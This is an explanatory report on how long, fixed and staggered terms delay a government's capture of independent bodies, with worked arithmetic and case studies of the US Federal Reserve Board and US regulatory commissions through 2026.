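# Staggered and long fixed terms as delays to institutional capture

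## How terms of office are meant to slow a takeover

Most democracies leave some decisions to bodies outside the government's direct control, such as a central bank that sets interest rates, a constitutional court that strikes down laws that break the constitution, or an election commission that runs the vote. Politicians usually choose the small board that makes each body's decisions. To stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once, many countries give members long terms that carry on through a change of government, forbid reappointment, and make the terms end on different dates. Term lengths and end dates determine how long these rules should delay a takeover, but the actual delay depends on who resigns, whom the government manages to dismiss, and whether parliament rewrites the law.

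### Why keep a board at a distance

The reasons differ from body to body. For central banks, economists cite time-inconsistency. Broz and Clark explain that a government has an incentive to promise low inflation and then break the promise, because looser money briefly raises growth and employment. Businesses and workers anticipate this, so they do not believe the promise. Giving the decision to people who do not face the next election is one way to make it believable. In *Central bank independence revisited*, a European Central Bank speech, Mersch (2017) described the aim as shielding central banks from short-term political influence.

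A constitutional court has to judge the majority's own laws. The Venice Commission (2022), which advises the Council of Europe's member states on constitutional law, considers such courts especially important where a ruling coalition is large enough to place its supporters in practically every state institution. It also warns that a court's judgments lose their value, even when they are sound, if the public sees the court as serving one side. Election commissions need independence from the government because it is a contestant in the elections they oversee.

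A formally independent body is captured when it decides as the government wishes. This usually happens through an appointed majority, meaning that one government or party has chosen enough members to decide the body's votes. Shortly after his inauguration in 2001, President George W. Bush put three new members on the five-seat Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator. Around 2003 the commission relaxed its rules on owning both television stations and newspapers. *Not So Independent Agencies*, a law article, links the policy change to the turnover, but only as speculation. One of the three new members was a Democrat. Counting appointments shows who chose the members but is weaker evidence of how they will vote, so an appointed majority makes capture possible without proving it.

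Terms of office also matter for compute keyholders, the people or bodies whose cryptographic keys would be required to authorize specified uses of large AI computing resources. If one government could replace enough of them within a single term, they would restrain it no better than a captured court does.

### Four rules that people run together

Descriptions of independent bodies often mention "long, fixed, staggered terms" in one breath. The words name separate rules with separate effects.

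A fixed term is a period of office that is set by law and continues through a change of government. A member with a fixed term therefore stays when the prime minister and other ministers leave. This delays a new government only until the term ends, so a two-year term delays it by at most two years.

Longer terms slow turnover, since doubling the term halves the number of seats that fall vacant each year. Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, modelled the choice of term length for central bankers and found that long terms reduce the role of electoral surprises but become a disadvantage if society's preferences change permanently.

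Making a term non-renewable removes a member's reason to please whoever decides on reappointment, though it does not change when the term ends. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, which the ECB lists under "personal independence". The Venice Commission also prefers long non-renewable terms, or at most one re-election. Other temptations remain, and *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, by Chilton, Epps and colleagues, discusses a "final period" problem, in which a judge whose term is about to end may start voting with a future employer in mind. One remedy it mentions is to bar departing judges from working for anyone with business before the court.

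Staggered terms end on different dates, so seats open up a few at a time. At the US Federal Reserve, for instance, governors have fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every second January. Staggering by itself does not change how long anyone serves or how many seats open up over a decade.

Lawmakers can stagger a board's terms without protecting its members from dismissal, or the reverse. *Statutory Characteristics of Multi-Member Bodies with Fixed Terms* lists US boards, including the Federal Election Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and records separately whether each has explicit staggering and explicit protection from dismissal. Many of the boards lack one or the other.

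### The basic arithmetic

Take a board with N seats and terms of T years, and space the expiries evenly. One seat falls vacant every T/N years. A government in office for M years fills about

M × N / T seats,

and it has chosen q members after about

q × T / N years.

If q is the number of votes the board needs to make a decision, the second formula gives the scheduled delay, which is the time between a government taking office and its appointees holding a majority if every member serves a full term.

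A hypothetical board has nine seats, nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, and decides by a majority of five. A government that starts with no allies on the board fills four seats in a four-year term, one short of a majority. If re-elected, it gets its fifth member during the first year of its second term. One scenario in the *MSC Simulator*, an online model of the US Supreme Court's future membership, uses this arrangement and gives each president about four appointments per term.

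The formulas are approximate because the wait depends on when the government takes office relative to the vacancies. If a seat on the model board falls vacant the day after the government takes office, the fifth vacancy comes just over four years in. If the previous vacancy fell the day before, the wait is nearly five years. In general, vacancy number q arrives between (q − 1) × T/N and q × T/N years after the government takes office. To guarantee the delay for every possible starting date, T must be long enough that the lower figure, (q − 1) × T/N, is at least M. With nine seats, five votes and a four-year government, the shortest term that meets this condition is nine years, so the model board has no margin. With an eight-year government, the shortest term is eighteen years.

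Most proposals to limit terms on the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices currently serve for life, also set the term at eighteen years. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Case for Supreme Court Term Limits* (2023) rejected twelve-year terms partly because a two-term president would appoint six of the nine justices. The table applies the formulas to nine seats and a majority of five.

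| Length of term | One vacancy every | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years | Years until five seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 8 months | 6 | all 9 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 9 years | 1 year | 4 | 8 | 4 to 5 |
| 12 years | 16 months | 3 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| 18 years | 2 years | 2 | 4 | 8 to 10 |
| 36 years | 4 years | 1 | 2 | 16 to 20 |

A board can require more than a simple majority to act. The action threshold is the number of members it needs in order to act, and the blocking minority is the smallest number that can stop it. On the model board both are five. If the action threshold is raised to six, a government needs between five and six years to control what the board does, but the blocking minority drops to four, which a government reaches within its first term. A higher threshold therefore hinders a government that wants to use the board but makes it easier for a government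 to paralyse it.

### When all the terms end together

The opposite of staggering is cohort expiry, where most or all terms end at about the same time. Suppose all nine terms on the model board end on the same day, once every nine years. A four-year government then fills either all nine seats or none. If the expiry date is unrelated to the election calendar, the chance that it falls within a given four-year mandate is four in nine.

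Under both staggering and cohort expiry, a four-year government fills four seats on average, and the average wait for a majority is four and a half years. Staggering reduces the spread, so that the wait is always between four and five years, while under cohort expiry it can be as short as one day or as long as nine years. Chilton and colleagues similarly note that "what matters is not the average but the variance" for the US Supreme Court, where total years of service per presidential term average out the same under any system of tenure.

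A majority can also exploit the date on which a board's terms all expire. If the terms end just before an election that the majority expects to lose, the majority can fill every seat before leaving office, and its successor must then wait almost nine years to do the same. The Venice Commission advises that judges' terms should not coincide with parliamentary terms, because a ruling party should never be able to pick every judge to its liking.

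Real boards often fall between the extremes. Albania's constitution renews a third of the constitutional court every three years, according to the Venice Commission's *Draft Opinion on the Appointment of Judges to the Constitutional Court* (2020). On the model board, that schedule would give a four-year government three seats two times out of three, and six seats, a majority, the third time. With renewal in batches, whether a government gets a majority again depends partly on luck.

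### What has to hold for the formula to work

The scheduled delay is a forecast of how long a government will need to capture an institution. It assumes that no member leaves early or is dismissed, vacancies fill on time, the law does not change, and appointees follow whoever appointed them. The actual delay is how long the government needs given the resignations, removals, blocked appointments and changes of law that occur.

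Some members leave before their terms end. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) studied 684 non-chair members of eleven US commissions and found that their average time in office fell from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s. On the model board, a four-year government falls one seat short of control, so a single resignation is enough to give it control, provided the departing member's term would have outlasted the government. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences recommends that a replacement serve only the rest of the unexpired term. This preserves the staggered schedule and prevents members from timing their retirement to give an ally a full term, but the sitting government still gets the extra seat until the unexpired term ends.

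Removal protection is a rule that lets a government dismiss a member before the term ends only for stated causes. Without it, a fixed term is only a maximum and may barely delay a takeover. At the European Central Bank, members can be dismissed early only for incapacity or serious misconduct, and the ECB says the Court of Justice of the European Union settles disputes. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 33 executive boards with at least one full-time member whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and found removal protection in the statutes of only 16.

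Such a rule also depends on the courts to enforce it. The law on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, permits the president to dismiss commissioners for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these. In June 2026 the Supreme Court found the firing lawful by six votes to three and overturned the 1935 precedent behind such protections, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling made an exception for the Federal Reserve's governors, as the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve* (2026) reported. The length of FTC commissioners' terms has not changed, but the terms no longer guarantee any delay.

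Delaying appointments shifts seats from one government to the next. In 2016 the US Senate's Republican majority refused to consider Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, and the vacancy passed to Obama's successor. On the model board, a government that inherits one empty seat fills five seats in four years instead of four seats. A government can also fill seats before its successor can, which was the central issue in Poland's dispute over judges chosen just before its 2015 election.

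If nobody fills the seats, the board can run out of members. The Venice Commission describes one European court that stopped operating for more than a year and a half because it had too few judges for a quorum, the minimum number who must sit. The common remedy is holdover, a rule that lets members stay in office after their terms end until their successors are in place. According to Human Rights Action's *Venice Commission* (2026), the commission's opinion on Montenegro called automatic extension the only reliable protection against such blockages.

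Holdover, which keeps a member in office until a successor is appointed, also allows anyone who can block an appointment to keep a friendly member in office past the end of the term by doing nothing. The Venice Commission wants holdover to remain an exception and not become "an institution". Whether the rule slows or speeds up a takeover depends on who can block the appointment and whose appointee currently holds the seat.

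A government with the votes to change the law can take control more directly. If it adds two seats to the model board and fills them, those seats and its four regular appointments give it six of eleven members, a majority, before its four-year term ends. It can also shorten the terms of sitting members. The Venice Commission accepts the introduction of limited terms but wants a transition period, and it regards a new limit that immediately removes sitting judges as a breach of their security of tenure.

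The formula also assumes that members stay loyal to whoever appointed them. Chilton and colleagues made a similar assumption in their simulations, where justices share the leanings of the president who appointed them. They call this standard in the academic literature and true on average, but note two exceptions. John Paul Stevens and David Souter were appointed by Republican presidents and became reliable members of the Supreme Court's liberal wing. A takeover is slower than the formula predicts if appointees are independent-minded, and faster if members chosen by the previous government drift towards the new one out of conviction or fear.

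### The democratic objection

The delay burdens voters who have just won an election. They chose a majority to change policy, and a board that the losers picked can obstruct it for years. A commentary in The Washington Times (2025) complained that US regulatory agencies are "indifferent to election results" and named staggered terms as one of the reasons. Despite the rhetoric, the complaint is serious, because nobody voted for the board, and the government that chose most of it may have lost because of the policies the board now defends.

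The standard reply is that staggered terms delay election winners' influence without denying it. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a US legal advocacy group, argues that fixed terms prevent a complete upheaval when a new administration arrives, while the president keeps some control through the appointments that do fall due. The Venice Commission similarly argues that limited terms on courts let successive parliamentary majorities choose judges of different tendencies. On the model board, a government that wins two elections in a row fills eight of the nine seats, and it gains control of the board after a little over four years in power.

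The reply is convincing for nine-year terms but much less so for thirty-six-year terms, under which voters who have changed their minds for good could wait two decades for a majority. It also assumes that the previous government filled its seats on schedule, but the terms protect a party that filled them out of turn just as much as one that waited.

Staggered terms also protect a board that has already been captured. On a nine-seat board with one vacancy a year, a government that stays in office for eight years can fill eight seats and capture the board. Its successor also fills only one seat a year, so if it lasts just four years, it ends one seat short of a majority.

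## The US Federal Reserve Board and its fourteen-year terms

A seven-member Board of Governors in Washington oversees the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. The president nominates the governors, the Senate confirms them, and a full term lasts fourteen years. If governors served full terms, a new president would need seven years to appoint a majority. In practice governors leave early, and George W. Bush had four appointees on the board after about a year and a half. Since August 2025 President Trump has tried to dismiss one governor and pressed another to resign. In early December 2026 he was still one seat short of a majority, though the governors' terms are only part of the reason.

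### Seven years on paper

One governor's term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. Congress arranged this in the Banking Act of 1935 by having the president set the first terms at different lengths, so that no more than one would end in any two-year period. Resignations do not change this schedule because a successor serves only the rest of the departing governor's term, according to the text of the law published by the Federal Reserve.

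Presidents take office on 20 January of an odd-numbered year. The first scheduled vacancy comes one year and eleven days later, and the others follow every two years. The fourth, which completes a majority of the seven seats, comes seven years and eleven days into the presidency. On schedule, a one-term president fills two seats, while a two-term president fills four and has a majority for just under a year. Because elections and expiries follow the same calendar, every president who starts with no allies on the board waits the same seven years for a majority, whereas on the model board the wait depended on when a government took office.

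The law lets the president remove a governor only "for cause", but does not define the phrase. The Federal Reserve says that governors "may not be removed from office for their policy views". A governor whose term has expired stays on until a successor takes office, and the president cannot appoint acting governors. He can fill a vacancy that arises while the Senate is in recess, but that appointment lapses at the end of the Senate's next session.

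The ban on reappointment applies only to governors who have served a full fourteen-year term, so someone who joins partway through another person's term can have a second one. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* lists three of the seven current governors (Christopher Waller, Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson) as filling unexpired terms and eligible for reappointment. Three more, Jerome Powell, Michelle Bowman and Lisa Cook, also joined on partial terms and later received full ones. Six of the seven therefore began with a term that a president could renew.

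### Governors leave early

Governors since 1936 have served an average of 6.8 years and a median of 5.2, according to the Congressional Research Service's membership history, *Federal Reserve Board*. Brookings counts only two governors in the past half-century who served more than fourteen years. Going by their service dates, these are Alan Greenspan and Edward Kelley. Jerome Powell also passed fourteen years in May 2026.

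Replacing the legal term in the formula with the average length of actual service gives an estimate of turnover. A president who serves four years then fills about 7 × 4 / 6.8 = 4.1 seats, twice the scheduled number, and should have filled a fourth after about 3.9 years. The mean is the right average to use, although people usually quote the median. If three people in turn hold a seat for one, two and eighteen years, the seat changes hands every seven years on average, which is their mean service. Their median service is two years, which would suggest far more turnover than there was.

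According to the governors' service dates, presidents filled a seat on the board 47 times during the twelve four-year presidential terms between January 1977 and January 2025, or 3.9 times per term. (This counts Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen twice each, because both left and came back, and leaves out reappointments of sitting governors.) The estimate is slightly higher than this because it assumes that no seat ever stands empty. The table also shows when four of each president's own choices first sat on the board together.

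| President | Seats filled in each four-year term | Four appointees on the board | Years after taking office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | 6 | July 1979 | 2.5 |
| Reagan | 2, then 6 | February 1986 | 5.0 |
| George H. W. Bush | 3 | never | – |
| Clinton | 4, then 2 | November 1997 | 4.8 |
| George W. Bush | 4, then 5 | August 2002 | 1.5 |
| Obama | 5, then 2 | May 2012 | 3.3 |
| Trump, first term | 4 | December 2020 | 3.9 |
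| Biden | 4 | September 2023 | 2.6 |

Seven of the eight presidents appointed a majority well before the seven years were up, five of them within four years. George H. W. Bush had little need to, because Reagan had appointed all seven governors by August 1988 and left him a board chosen by their own party. George W. Bush in 2006 and Obama in 2014 had also appointed every sitting governor, though no president could appoint more than four if everyone served a full term.

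Resignations also cluster, which makes the delay hard to predict. Four of the seven governors left within nine months: Elizabeth Duke in August 2013, Bernanke in January 2014, Sarah Bloom Raskin in March and Jeremy Stein in May. Only Powell's term was due to end in that period, and Obama reappointed him.

Some seats stayed empty for a long time. Raskin's was vacant for six years and nine months, until Waller took it in December 2020. The board had all seven members only about two-fifths of the time from August 1979 to May 2026, and at no time between September 2013 and July 2022. Vacancies lower the number of votes needed for a majority. Trump did not get his fourth appointee until the last weeks of his first term, but from November 2018 his three appointees were already a majority of the five governors then in office.

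The law gives governors a mild incentive to complete their fourteen-year terms. A governor who leaves early may not work for a member bank of the Federal Reserve for two years, while one who completes the term may do so at once. This has plainly not been enough to keep governors in office, even though a full term would let them outlast a president. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, notes that governors tend to leave once their time as chair or vice chair is over, and that staying to the end of a term would break with recent practice.

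### One appointee short

When Trump began his second term, Bowman and Waller, whom he had appointed in his first, were still on the board. The Senate had confirmed Waller by 48 votes to 47 in December 2020, a month after Trump lost re-election. With scheduled vacancies in January 2026 and January 2028, Trump could expect to have his fourth appointee on the board three years into the new term. The seven-year wait protects a board much better from a new president than from one who returns after four years away.

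Adriana Kugler, a Biden appointee, resigned in August 2025, before her term ended on 31 January 2026. Trump's economic adviser Stephen Miran took her seat 39 days later and stayed on after the term ended, under the holdover rule, until Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice as chair, replaced him in May 2026. Kugler's resignation therefore brought a scheduled vacancy forward by less than six months rather than adding one. The table counts Powell as Obama's appointee because Obama put him on the board, though Trump made him chair in 2018.

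| Date | Event | Trump appointees |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump's second term begins | 2 of 7 |
| 8 August 2025 | Kugler resigns | 2 of 6 |
| 16 September 2025 | Miran joins | 3 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Warsh replaces Miran; Powell stays as governor | 3 of 7 |
| 29 June 2026 | Supreme Court leaves Cook in office | 3 of 7 |
| Early December 2026 | White House hearing on Cook still ahead | 3 of 7 |
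| 31 January 2028 | Powell's term ends | 4 of 7, if the Senate confirms a successor |

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Cook's term runs until January 2038. On 20 August 2025, as the Supreme Court later recounted, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency posted a letter on social media accusing her of mortgage fraud. The alleged fraud dated from 2021, before she joined the board, and she denies it. Five days after the post, Trump wrote to her that he was removing her "effective immediately". Cook sued, and on 9 September a district judge ordered that she keep her post during the lawsuit. Six days later, an appeals court refused to suspend the order.

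In *Trump v. Cook*, the government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order, and on 29 June 2026 the court refused by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion rejected the government's claim that the president alone decides what counts as cause. The majority held that courts can review a dismissal and can keep a governor in office while they do so. It also held that the law entitles a governor to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that Trump had given Cook neither. It upheld the restriction on removal as constitutional on the same day that the court struck down similar protections for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

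The order keeping a governor in office during the case matters most for measuring delay. The government had argued that any remedy, probably back pay, should wait until the litigation was over. If the court had agreed, a president could have dismissed a governor and filled the seat, and the new majority could have been voting for years before a court found the dismissal unlawful.

The court did not decide whether Trump had cause. It found the government's definition of cause, which covered any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", too lenient, and Cook's, which was close to inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, too strict. The majority called for a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. It did not settle whether a false statement on a private mortgage application,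 made before the governor took office, would meet that threshold, and it left the facts of the case to the lower courts. According to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*, published the day of the ruling, future presidents can still fire governors if they establish legal cause more carefully.

The protection is probably less fragile than the five-to-four vote makes it look. Only one of the four dissenters, Justice Thomas, said he would strike it down if the court reached the question. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected to deciding so much on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett thought the constitutional question lay outside the case, although she saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The government had not challenged the protection. But all four dissenters were willing to let Cook's dismissal take effect while she fought it, and even with the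 protection intact, that would have damaged a board one seat away from a new majority.

Trump used the ruling as a guide to his next steps. In October he created a "committee of inquiry" and, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026), told Cook to answer its questions at the White House in early November. The hearing was then postponed to December. Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that lawyers for both sides asked the judge on 6 November to pause the court case.

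The committee consists of Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice as labor secretary and his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook has refused to appear before it. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes her lawyer calling the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". Officials have threatened to proceed without her and to hold her absence against her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. If the committee finds cause and Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide what "cause" means. Cook has stayed on the board for more than fifteen months since the letter that was supposed to remove her immediately.

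### Powell's decision to stay

Powell's four-year term as chair ended in May 2026, but his separate term as a governor runs until January 2028. Chairs normally leave the board when their term as chair ends. The last one to stay on for more than a few weeks was Marriner Eccles, who gave up the chair in 1948 and remained a governor until 1951.

Powell's reason for staying was a Justice Department criminal investigation into his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating the Federal Reserve's headquarters. The investigation became public in January 2026, and Powell said it was part of an effort to pressure the bank over interest rates. The department closed it in April, but Powell said he would not leave until it was "well and truly over, with transparency and finality". He later added that the administration's wider legal actions against the bank had left him "no choice but to stay".

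By autumn the first of these reasons had mostly gone. The Fed's inspector general found no grounds to suspect a crime, but faulted the management of a project whose construction costs had more than doubled to $2.5 billion (Brown, 2026, *Fed watchdog clears former chair Powell in renovation probe*). Trump wrote that the report meant Powell should "be forced to resign" (Heltman, 2026, *Trump says IG report means Powell must be 'forced to resign'*). Two days later the attorney general said he would not reopen the case (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*). Powell was still a governor in early November, and the investigation, if it was meant to push him out, seems to have led him to stay.

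Powell has stayed on the board beside his successor as chair, and Williams (2026) warned in *Who really controls the Fed board?* that this could lead to a power struggle because the board has few explicit rules on how it governs itself. There is also a fair democratic complaint that one unelected official has made an elected president wait for a vacancy that custom would have given him in 2026. Still, Powell is using a right that Congress wrote into the law, and the president knew when the term would end.

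### What a fourth governor would be worth

The board alone decides on banking regulation, so a fourth Trump appointee could matter a great deal there. Interest rates are set by the Federal Open Market Committee, whose twelve voting members are the seven governors and five presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Trump's appointees hold three of the twelve votes, according to 中财网's *“新美联储通讯社”：特朗普“掌控美联储”计划迎最大障碍* (2026), a Chinese summary of an analysis by the Wall Street Journal reporter Nick Timiraos. A fourth appointee would still leave them three votes short of a majority.

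Appointees have not always produced the policy the president wanted. Miran voted for easier money at all six meetings he attended, and another official joined him at only one. In September 2026, with Warsh in the chair, the committee raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, against Trump's wishes. The number of Trump's appointees would not have predicted that rise well. Trump blamed what he called a "political" board for holding Warsh back.

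A majority of governors can indirectly influence the other five votes. The regional banks' own boards choose their presidents, but the governors must approve the choice. The governors' terms are staggered, but all twelve regional presidents have five-year terms that expire as a cohort, in February of years ending in one or six. A US president who controlled four governors when those terms expired could have them block the reappointment of any of the twelve.

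The regional presidents' terms were due to end in February 2026. In December 2025 all seven governors, including Trump's three appointees, voted to renew eleven of the twelve presidents; the other was about to resign. *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move* (Ma 2025) described the vote as getting ahead of a possible shake-up. The terms next end in February 2031, after Trump's own term. The renewals may not protect the presidents until then, because a 2019 Justice Department opinion concluded that the governors can remove a regional president at will. No court has tested that opinion, and Brookings considers the law unclear.

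### What kept the majority away

The fourteen-year terms limited Trump to two scheduled vacancies in four years, with the second due in January 2028. This limit held only because he could not dismiss governors at will. If he could have, two dismissals and two quick confirmations would have given him a majority in the first months of 2025.

The courts protected Cook's seat. If her dismissal had taken effect on 25 August 2025 and the Senate had confirmed a replacement as fast as it confirmed Miran after Kugler left, Trump would have had four governors by early October 2025. That was less than nine months into his term and well before the regional presidents' terms expired. The four would have had enough votes to block the regional presidents' renewals, but nobody can know whether they would have done so, given that the three governors he did have voted for the renewals.

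Powell chose to stay on the board, although no court or rule required it. Had he followed custom and left in May 2026, Trump would have had a fourth vacancy to fill and more than seven months to fill it while Republicans still controlled the Senate. Trump would have gained a majority if either Cook or Powell had left, so preventing one took both the court ruling in Cook's case and Powell's decision to stay. Both depended on the long terms, which gave Cook a post to defend in court and Powell one to keep. Over the previous half-century, however, most governors with the same fourteen-year terms left early voluntarily.

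The Senate played a smaller part at first. Thom Tillis, an outgoing Republican senator, blocked Federal Reserve nominations for a time. *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Timiraos called this and other checks "piecemeal". The Senate may matter most from January 2027, when Democrats take control after winning it in the November elections. Only one Democratic senator voted to confirm Warsh. Irwin expects Democrats to block any nominee they consider too close to the administration, and Elizabeth Warren, who has called Warsh a "sock puppet", is set to chair the committee that handles nominations.

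If the Senate has not confirmed a successor by the time Powell's term ends on 31 January 2028, the holdover rule lets him stay in his seat, possibly until Trump leaves office in January 2029. The president can use a recess appointment to fill a seat without Senate confirmation only if the Senate goes into recess and the seat falls vacant during that recess.

Irwin points out that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may now feel freer to leave because they can expect the Senate to reject a bad replacement. But leaving could harm the board's independence. If Trump succeeded in dismissing Cook, Powell then resigned, and the Senate confirmed no one, five governors would remain: Barr, Jefferson and Trump's three appointees. Trump's appointees would have only three of the ten votes on the rate-setting committee, but they would have three of the five on the board. That is the same majority they had in November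 2018, and Trump would have gained it without any new confirmations.

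## US regulatory and election commissions with shorter staggered terms

Most independent US commissions have about five members who serve staggered terms of five to seven years, compared with fourteen years at the Federal Reserve. Examples include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The law usually limits any one political party to a bare majority of seats, or three out of five. *The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) notes that the president can name the chair without Senate approval at eight of the eleven major commissions.

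For most of the past century, a president who took the White House from the other party waited a little over a year for his party to gain a majority on a commission with staggered terms. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members without giving the reasons the law required, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could. The dismissals saved him less time than one might expect, and they helped leave at least two commissions unable to act.

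### What the party cap does to the wait

On a five-seat commission with five-year terms, one term ends each year. A president who starts with no appointees on the commission needs two to three years to appoint three members.

The party cap usually makes the wait for a party majority much shorter. If the outgoing president's party holds three seats, the new president's party normally holds the other two and needs only one more, which it gets when the first opposing member's term ends. If the five terms end in random order, there is a 60% chance that the first to end belongs to an opponent, a 30% chance that the president has to wait for the second, and a 10% chance that the president has to wait for the third. The average wait is one year.

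The cap therefore protects the losing party's two seats, which give that party a head start when it next wins the presidency. The size of this advantage depends on whether members vote with their party.

### How long presidents waited

In *Not So Independent Agencies*, Neal Devins and David Lewis measured both kinds of majority. Their data cover twelve commissions and the first terms of presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush, for a total of ninety president-commission pairs. They left out presidents in office when a commission was created, because those presidents had chosen every member.

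Presidents got a majority from their own party after nine or ten months on average, and the only one who failed to get one was Jimmy Carter, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The wait averaged one or two months when a president succeeded someone from the same party, and thirteen or fourteen when the presidency changed parties. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of the members themselves, and about one in ten never did.

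Both figures are close to what the terms alone would produce, which is about twelve months for a party majority after a change of party and thirty months for a majority of the president's own appointees. The match is partly luck, since term lengths vary and slow confirmations offset early resignations. At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, presidents usually got their majority years earlier than the terms alone would produce one.

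Takeovers were slower than Devins and Lewis had expected. New presidents inherit more empty seats after a change of party (0.76 per commission, against 0.39 otherwise), but the extra seats had belonged to the new president's own party, so filling them only restores that party's position. Outgoing presidents contribute to this by giving the longest-lasting appointments to their own party.

Members from the losing party also hold on to their seats. After a change of party in the White House, they left an average of four and a half months before their terms ended, compared with eleven months for members from the new president's party. Many stayed past the end of their terms under holdover rules. A quarter of the commissioners who left during George W. Bush's first term had done so.

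The wait for a party majority has grown somewhat. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush waited twenty months on average, partly because the Senate took longer to confirm nominees. For 2008 to 2021, Devins and Lewis put the wait at twelve to seventeen months on the commissions they had studied before, and at seventeen to twenty months when they included smaller agencies.

### Earlier departures

Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, found that the average time in office has fallen at eight of the eleven commissions they studied. The table shows their averages, including chairs, for five commissions with five seats each, and what those averages would mean for a president who starts with no appointees.

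| Commission | Legal term | Average service | Scheduled wait for three appointees | Wait at average service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 5 years | 4.1 years | 2 to 3 years | 2.4 years |
| National Labor Relations Board | 5 years | 4.5 years | 2 to 3 years | 2.7 years |
| Federal Communications Commission | 5 years | 5.9 years | 2 to 3 years | 3.6 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 7 years | 5.4 years | 2.8 to 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
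| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 7 years | 5.6 years | 2.8 to 4.2 years | 3.3 years |

Service can exceed the legal term because presidents reappoint some members and others stay on as holdovers. Federal Reserve governors have terms twice as long as those of FTC commissioners, but in the same data they serve an average of 6.6 years, only about a year longer than the commissioners. The jobs differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making a term much longer than people want to serve adds little delay.

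Average service fell to 3.9 years for non-chair members appointed in the 2010s, but the true decline is probably smaller. Feinstein and Zaring left out everyone still in office when they collected the data in early 2022, which lowers the 2010s average. For example, they counted a member who joined in 2018 and quit in 2020, but not one who joined the same day and stayed. The year of appointment also explains only about two percent of the variation in how long these members served.

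Across all members, the average fell from 5.6 years for those appointed in 1980–1999 to 4.6 years for those appointed in 2000–2019. On a five-seat commission, that would cut the wait for three appointees from 3.3 years to 2.8.

*Not So Independent Agencies* found that members were leaving closer to the end of their terms than they used to. By George W. Bush's presidency the average commissioner left only two months early, compared with nine to seventeen months between 1930 and 1980. This seems to contradict the other study, but one measures how early members leave and the other measures how long they serve in total. A member who takes over the last two years of someone else's term and then leaves has stayed to the end by the first measure but served two years by the second. Total service also falls if presidents reappoint fewer members, even when nobody resigns early.

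When a member from the president's own party resigns, the president replaces one ally with another, and the party balance stays the same. This may be why shorter service has not visibly shortened the wait for a party majority.

### Party loyalty and what officials report

A party majority helps a president only if members vote along party lines, and at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) they largely do. *Not So Independent Agencies* cites Daniel Ho's analysis of roughly 100,000 votes by 46 FCC commissioners between 1965 and 2006. Ho found that a commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes, even after accounting for the appointing president's party. So a Democrat whom a Republican president appoints to satisfy the party cap still tends to vote as a Democrat.

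Senators increasingly make presidents pair nominees, one from each party, and let the opposition party's Senate leaders choose its nominee. Ho found that the Senate confirmed 24 percent of nominees in such batches before 1980 and 48 percent afterwards.

The evidence that commissions with a friendly majority follow the president is weaker. Devins and Lewis called that part of their argument "more impressionistic". One of their tests counted how often four commissions filed Supreme Court briefs that conflicted with the government's. They found no conflicts in 157 cases between 1995 and 2004, but their table shows only two or three in 68 cases during the 1970s, too few to support much of a trend.

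Devins, Lewis and their colleagues surveyed 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives across the federal government in 2014 and 2020. Executives rated the White House's influence over their agency's policy from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Independent agencies averaged 1.82 in 2014 and 2.19 in 2020, well below the 2.93 and 3.05 for agencies under the president's direct control. By this measure, the independent design reduces direct pressure.

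But executives at both kinds of agency gave the political appointees in charge the same high rating, about 3.1. At the major commissions, the rating was about 3.4. Respondents to the 2020 survey also rated how much an agency's agenda had changed after the election, on a scale from 0 to 3. The major commissions averaged 1.67 and agencies under direct control averaged 1.95, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The FCC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination, were in the top third of all agencies for change.

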